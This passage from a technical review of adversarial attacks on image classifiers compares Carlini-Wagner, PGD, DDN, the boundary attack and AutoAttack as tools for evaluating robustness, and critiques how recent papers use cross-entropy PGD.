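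However, rankings of software can be unfair to the underlying methods. Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack, the best in their own 2019 tests, is among the five worst in AttackBench for L2 distance. On the undefended network, the Foolbox implementation made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, and it succeeded on only 5.4% of images. It apparently kept looking for a misclassified starting image and never began to follow the boundary. Brendel and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting from real images of other classes.

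DDN's position may not last either, since Scionis and colleagues' 2026 ensembles for L2 distance left it out.

### Simpler attacks and minimum-distance attacks

In 2022, Carlini judged that the original attack was too complicated. It combined Adam, 10,000 steps, a search over $c$ and the tanh substitution, and he recalled that each component "gave something like a 5% improvement". He wrote that plain gradient descent without them still makes a perfectly usable attack, and that PGD is "simpler, and as a result, better".

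The 5% figure is a recollection, and the 2016 results suggest that it overstates the benefit of the tanh substitution, which did no better than projection overall. Even if four components each reduced the distance by 5%, together they would reduce it by only about 19%, whereas the original attack's distances were 36% to 80% smaller than DeepFool's. Most of that advantage must therefore have come from something else, probably from running gradient descent for long enough on a suitable loss, which margin-loss PGD also does.

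Carlini also argues that simple attacks are easier to adapt to new defences. He compares adapting an attack to debugging, which is harder than writing the code. Someone who has used all their ingenuity on the basic attack will struggle to modify it when a defence breaks one of its parts. PGD has fewer parts to check, and a researcher can replace its loss without retuning $c$.

This argument is good against the 2016 algorithm but weaker against minimum-distance attacks in general. DDN is a minimum-distance attack with no $c$ and no tanh substitution, and a single run still gives the model's accuracy at every perturbation budget.

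Minimum-distance attacks can also outperform PGD at a fixed budget. Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with tuned cross-entropy PGD for L-infinity distance, and theirs left lower accuracy on all six networks in the untargeted tests. The difference was only 0.1 points on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but 11.0 points on the MNIST network, where PGD left 60.1% accuracy and their attack left 49.1%. Using Adam in PGD lowered its figure to 53.4%, so the optimiser accounts for more than half of that gap. They didn't test PGD with the margin loss, which might have narrowed the gap further.

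### Current practice

AutoAttack combines several attacks, which has largely settled the question of which to use for claims about a fixed perturbation budget. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

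AutoAttack includes neither the original Carlini–Wagner attack nor plain margin-loss PGD, but its DLR loss is a rescaled margin loss and its FAB attack is a minimum-distance attack. A separate column for margin-loss PGD therefore adds little to a full AutoAttack result. Cinà and colleagues point out that RobustBench evaluates defences at a single perturbation budget, so a minimum-distance attack can still add robust accuracy at other budgets.

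Some researchers still rely on cross-entropy PGD alone. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) describes AutoAttack as more reliable but evaluates small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 20-step PGD and three restarts. Durgule argues that 20 steps are enough because the loss levelled off before the end. This is weak evidence, since the loss also levelled off in Park and colleagues' cross-entropy attack, which left 88% accuracy on a network with no robustness.

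Durgule's results give another reason not to rely on the loss curve. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. The number of steps before each image's first misclassification separated the networks more clearly. These networks had ordinary adversarial training, so changing the attack's loss would probably move their measured accuracy by only a point or two. Running margin-loss PGD as well would check this with little extra compute.
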